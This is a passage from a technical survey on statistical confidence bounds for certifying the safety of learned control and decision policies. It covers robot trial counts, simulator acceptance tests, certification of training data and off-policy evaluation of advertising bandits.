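*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the full data set both to choose policies and to test them. It adds randomness to make the selection stable, which means that changing one record has little effect on the probability of choosing any policy. The chosen policies then depend only weakly on chance variation in the data, so a modest correction to their bounds is enough to account for the selection.

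One method was used to decide which users of a technology company should receive text messages. It found policies that met the safety requirements up to 300% more often than the standard approaches. The method requires a fixed list of candidate policies and data from an experiment that made one decision per user with known probabilities. The version that performs better in practice has only a large-sample guarantee.

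A simple way to correct for repeated looks is to divide δ among them, for example δ/2 for the first and δ/4 for the second. In the cart example, the first look would then require 72 clean episodes instead of 59. A confidence sequence is usually more efficient. It is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however long the series continues, so the evaluator can look at any time and stop for any reason.

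One way to construct such a sequence is to bet against the claim that the cart is unsafe. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 0.99/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 = 1, and if the failure rate is higher, the expected multiplier is lower. In either case, a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the stake has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore accept the cart whenever the stake reaches 20, and an unsafe cart has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however often the hospital checks. Repeating the calculation for every possible failure rate gives the full confidence sequence.

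| Failures so far | Episodes needed, one look planned in advance | Episodes needed, looking after every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

(Calculated for a limit of 5% on the failure rate and δ = 0.05. The first column uses Clopper and Pearson's method and the second uses the bet described above.)

In this example, being able to check the bound at any time requires about a quarter more episodes. In 2024, Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues published confidence sequences for values estimated from another policy's data. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses them to compare m candidate policies, with a failure probability of δ/m for each policy's sequence. The method drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound, and stops when only one remains.

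The logging policy may change as data accumulate, provided its probabilities are known at every step. In Molitor's formula, the main term of the margin is about 1.5 times as large as in the empirical Bernstein inequality when the accumulated variance reaches 1,000, and about 1.6 times as large at a million. The method assumes that policy values stay constant, so it accounts for repeated checks of the data but not for changes in those values over time.

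Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences to decide when to stop simulating a system. On average, their tool needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool. Part of that reduction came from a better sampling strategy and from a test that bounds values without estimating transition probabilities.

### Harm that the cost does not record

A bound applies only to the reward or cost in the data. Deaths after discharge were not available in the second sepsis database, so Komorowski and colleagues counted every patient who left hospital alive as a survivor. In the database they used for training, 11.3% of patients died in hospital but 18.9% died within 90 days. If the second database was similar, they counted about two in five of the patients who died within 90 days as survivors.

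Missing values can hide harm in the same way. Rhee's standard reward included the change in stroke severity over the first day, but about 80% of records lacked this measurement, and the reward treated each missing value as zero. If a patient worsened but had no second measurement, the reward therefore included no penalty at that stage.

Many theorems take the cost as given, so they don't address errors in how it is measured. Lu and Yi, for example, bound the probability that total cost exceeds a limit, which is stricter than bounding its average, but they assume that the cost of each action in each state is known. If hospital staff report only 40% of cart collisions, a valid 1% limit on reported collisions is compatible with a true rate of 2.5%. Reviewing video of a random sample of crossings would reveal the difference, but collecting more staff reports would not.

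The reviewers still have to know which harms to look for. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the safety of the AI Clinician and defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. With these definitions, reviewers can check for dangerous doses directly, whereas the original reward penalized a dangerous dose only if the patient died.

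## Settings in which the bounds have been tight enough to decide

In most of the decisions that exact bounds have settled, evaluators could run the policy itself, so the bound did not depend on the horizon or the number of actions. Single-step decisions evaluated from logged data are the next most common, because each importance weight contains only one probability ratio.

### Fifty trials on a robot

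Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. Its policy works from camera images, so its states could not be counted. They ran it 50 times with unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, and 50 times with a second red object in view. It succeeded 38 times in the first setting, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 64.1% on its success rate, and 4 times in the second, which gives a bound of 3.5%. A user who requires a success rate of 60% could deploy it in the first setting but not in the second.

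The decision depends on using an exact binomial method. From the same 38 successes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.587, just short of the requirement, while Clopper and Pearson's method gives about 0.64. Because counts are whole numbers, Clopper and Pearson's method usually errs less often than δ allows. Vincent and colleagues use a refinement that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which raises the error rate to δ and tightens the bound. For 38 successes, the refined bound falls somewhere between 0.64 and 0.66, so two teams with identical results can report different bounds.

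Fifty trials can still be too few to approve a policy whose true success rate is close to the requirement. If the requirement is 60%, a policy needs at least 37 successes in 50 trials for its Clopper-Pearson lower bound to exceed it. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 37.

These bounds assume that trials are independent and conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues, for example, warn against testing at sunset, while the light is changing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared set-up, a single operator or continuous operation can make trials resemble one another. Fifty such trials contain less information than fifty independent ones, and the formula does not correct for that.

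### Comparing two robot policies

Showing that one policy beats another usually takes more trials than comparing one policy with a fixed floor, because both success rates are uncertain. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first chooses the allowed error rate and the maximum number of trials. STEP then computes which pairs of success counts justify stopping, spreading the allowed error evenly over the planned trials. With 50 planned trials and a 5% error rate, each trial can add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of wrongly declaring a winner.

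| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill, familiar and unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 8 to 13 |
| Folding a towel, longer and shorter training | 92% and 56% | 19 to 23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two published models | 76% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket, simulated | 56% and 40% | 131 |
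| Stacking a cube, simulated | 3% and 0% | 225 |

(From Snyder and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The error rate is 5% for the real robots and 1% for each simulated task. The first row compares one policy under two conditions.)

The ranges in the first two rows show that planning for more trials than necessary adds few trials to the test. On the towel task, STEP stopped after 19 trials of each policy when the planned maximum was 50, and after 23 when it was 500. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would have to plan for about 500 trials if the true success rates equalled the observed ones. *Physical AI* gives a similar figure for a test of fixed size, which needs about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% level.

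A more detailed score can reduce these numbers. If one policy completes 90% of a task and another never moves, both have a success rate of zero, and a test based on success learns nothing from them. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore use scores between 0 and 1 in a test called N-SCORE. It works like the bet against an unsafe cart, but each pair of trials multiplies the stake by

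1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator again stops when the stake reaches 20. If the new policy scored 0.9 and the old one 0.5 every time, with ξ fixed at 0.5, the stake would reach 20 after 17 pairs.

On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests based on success alone. However, its conclusion is about average progress, and a policy can make more progress on average while finishing the task less often. A user who needs finished tasks should therefore test the completion rate.

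### Acceptance tests in a simulator

GS and colleagues ran each of 12 policies for 10,000 simulated episodes without added noise, and only two met the 5% limit on failures. Nine of the ten rejected policies failed in more than 7% of episodes, and most of those could have been rejected after far fewer episodes. Four failures in 20 episodes are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate exceeds 5%.

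A policy needs more episodes to pass as its failure rate gets closer to the limit. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes are enough to show that the rate is under a 5% limit if none fails. With 10 failures it takes 306 episodes, and with 100 it takes 2,275. The policy that GS and colleagues rejected at an observed failure rate of 4.6% would have needed about 16,000 episodes to pass at that rate, given their correction for nine noise settings. They suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible, which saves effort but requires a confidence sequence instead of their fixed-sample bound.

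The verdict depended more on the definition of failure than on the statistics. On a navigation task with small adversarial disturbances, the upper limit on the failure rate averaged 3.3% when failure meant a safety cost above 100 in an episode. The limit was 20% with a threshold of 50 and 48% with a threshold of 25. The developers had trained this policy to keep its average cost below 25. An evaluator should therefore set the threshold before seeing the results and be able to say what harm it represents.

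Bounds can also guide further training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* uses simulated episodes to mark out two regions of states, one under a strict limit on violations and one under a looser limit. A generative model then produces states in the looser region but not the strict one, and the policy trains on those. Using a bound to choose where to collect more data is less risky than using it to approve a policy.

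### One hundred episodes, or two thousand

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, show that the amount of data needed to support a safety statement depends on the statement's form. For each of 15 simulated robot tasks, they trained five policies to imitate selected episodes from the task's logs. Each task has a cost budget of 20 or 25 per episode. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and used the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the share of episodes that went over budget.

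With all tasks combined, this limit was 22% at 90% confidence, compared with 63% for policies that imitated the complete logs. The limit differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Limit on share of episodes over budget | Upper bound on average cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.5% | 5.8 | 20 |
| Hopper | 4.5% | 13.1 | 20 |
| PointGoal2 | 32% | 24.0 | 25 |
| CarButton2 | 25% | 26.1 | 25 |
| PointCircle2 | 87% | 130.8 | 25 |

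(From Haroon and Fleming, at δ = 0.1. The first limit pools 500 episodes from five policies; the second uses 2,000 episodes per policy and reports the worst of the five.)

The benchmark's own criterion is that the average cost stays within budget, and 100 episodes were too few to establish this for any policy. An episode's cost can be as high as 1,000, so with 100 episodes and δ = 0.1, the range term of the empirical Bernstein inequality is about 71, even if every observed cost is zero. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran 2,000 new episodes of each policy, which lowered the range term to 3.5, and certified all five policies on 10 of the 15 tasks.

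PointGoal2 passed the test on average cost, although up to 32% of its episodes may exceed the budget. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether harm comes from total cost over many episodes or from single bad episodes.

Pooling the five policies is also a problem for anyone who will deploy only one, because the pooled limit of 29% on episodes over budget describes a policy picked at random from the five. On a task called PointCircle1, three policies had average costs below 8, while the other two averaged 28 and 59. It would be better to test the policy chosen for deployment, where 100 episodes, all within budget, would give a limit of 2.3%.

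### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming also certify the training data before there is a policy to run. They rank the logged episodes by an estimated safety score, then have a labeller mark whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes went over budget. The labels are used in an exact test of whether at most 25% of a top-ranked selection is unsafe. They start with the top 15% of the log and test larger selections until one fails. Each test can use the full δ because the order is fixed and a false certificate can occur only if the first selection that is actually too unsafe passes.

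The method issued a certificate on four of the 15 tasks. Only a certified selection goes on to the next step, which keeps the half with the highest returns. The method did not certify the selection on the Hopper task, and when Haroon and Fleming took the next step anyway, the average cost rose to 82, against a budget of 20.

The certificates also helped an existing learning method, which exceeded the budget by nearly half on two navigation tasks when trained on complete logs. After retraining on certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs on the four certified tasks.

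The number of labels needed for a certificate depends mainly on how far the safest available selection is below the 25% limit. With a gap of 13 percentage points, about 140 labels give an even chance of a certificate, while a gap of 4 points requires about 1,060. Certificates deserve little trust in settings where they are rarely issued. On the Ant task, only 25 of 6,000 draws of 200 labels produced a certificate, and all 25 were false. The guarantee still holds, because δ allows false certificates in up to 10% of all draws and they occurred in only 0.4%.

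Training on a certified data set does not guarantee a safe policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20, which became clear only when the policy was run.

### Failures rarer than one in 10,000

A limit of 5% or 1% is too lenient for serious injuries. Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure (ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999)). A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. If each supervised robot trial takes five minutes, 30,000 trials take 2,500 hours.

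A better inequality can't reduce this number. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 episodes has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without a failure, so a rule that accepted the policy after such a run would err too often.

The policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails once in 20,000 episodes meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a policy needs a failure rate of about 1 in 580,000 or lower.

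A simulator can easily run 30,000 episodes, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. In GS and colleagues' tests, one navigation policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and 39% with moderate sensor noise. The statistical margin was less than half a percentage point without noise and about one point with it. A small error in how the simulator models the sensors could therefore matter far more than the sampling error that δ covers.

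Staged tests can reduce the number of real trials needed if the evaluator knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the hospital cart can hit someone only when a person steps out in front of it, and this happens in one episode in 100. If the hospital staged that situation 299 times without a collision, it could bound the failure rate in that situation below 1%, and the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. These bounds hold only if the one-in-100 figure is right, the staging is realistic, and the cart can't hit someone in any other way.

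### One-step decisions from logs

Recommendation and advertising systems often make one choice per visit and can record the probability of each choice. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) uses such logs to decide when a new policy should take over. A contextual bandit is a one-step problem in which the system receives some information before it chooses. The paper's algorithm, SEA, trains a new policy while the current one serves users, and switches once the new policy's lower bound on value is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound. The new policy then produces data on choices that the old one rarely made.

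SEA uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, in which the largest possible weighted reward is the highest reward divided by the smallest logged probability. Suppose a website shows one of ten advertisements on each visit and its current policy has a click rate of 5%. A new policy would always show one particular advertisement, which has a click rate of 6%. If the current policy chooses evenly among the ten, SEA needs about 104,000 visits to switch at δ = 0.05 for each bound. If the current policy instead shows a different advertisement 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time, SEA needs about 830,000 visits, because the smallest logged probability is 1% rather than 10%.

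Bounding the difference between the two policies directly requires less data than comparing two separate bounds. With even probabilities, it would take about 45,000 visits for the same total error probability of 10%.

SEA's safety theorem limits the chance of a wrong switch to 2δ at any one time, but the algorithm checks after every visit, so the chance of a wrong switch at some point can be higher. The algorithm also tests the new policy on the same records it used for training. A few planned tests on separate records, with δ divided among them, would fix both problems.

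When there are several candidates, Kuzborskij and colleagues choose the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. This keeps a candidate from winning just because a few heavily weighted records happened to give it a high estimate. How tight their bound is depends largely on the effective sample size, but the bound also has large constants. By their formula, a margin of 0.10 at δ = 0.05 requires about 8,800 records even when the candidate is identical to the logging policy, compared with 150 for Hoeffding's inequality. Their method is more useful when the weights vary widely, because Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 million records for the same margin if weights can reach 100.

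There is less evidence about what companies use. Jagerman and colleagues write that it is common in industry to deploy a new policy periodically after it does well on held-out data. Their experiments represent this practice with a version of SEA that has no confidence bounds. They also report that algorithms that learn while serving users can show people poor results early on and have had limited use in production systems. Their experiments used text classification and document retrieval, so they do not show that a company has relied on a confidence bound in a live service.

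### What each setting requires

With longer sequences, exact bounds from another policy's data have been useful mainly when the new policy stayed close to the old one, as in the advertising simulator, or when the environment was small, as in Baheri and Wei's grid. *Conformal Policy Control* also keeps the new policy close to a safe one, but it limits average risk instead of giving a high-probability bound.

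| Setting | Statement obtainable | What drives the sample size | Worked sample size | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own episodes | The failure rate is below a limit | The limit, and how far the true rate is below it | 59 clean episodes for 5%; 30,000 for 0.01% | Test conditions match those in use |
| One-step logs | The new policy is better than the current one | The smallest logged probability and the size of the improvement | 104,000 visits for click rates of 5% and 6% | The logged probabilities are correct |
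| Short sequences, small policy change | The new policy's value is above a floor | The product of the probability ratios | 2 million episodes of 20 steps (advertising simulator) | The logged probabilities are correct and the environment is stable |
| Small finite models | The probability of harm is below a limit | Records per state-action pair, possible successors and the horizon | 12,000 episodes of 16 steps for a limit of 10% (Baheri and Wei's grid) | The state contains all relevant history |
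| Long sequences with function approximation | Usually only an approximate interval | How well the logs cover the new policy's states, and the horizon | About 10¹⁴ records for an error of 0.1 (the example with ten features) | The chosen functions can represent the values |

(The first four rows use 95% confidence, except that the comparison of one-step policies uses two 95% bounds. The last row is an order of magnitude from a theoretical rate and leaves out an unknown constant.)
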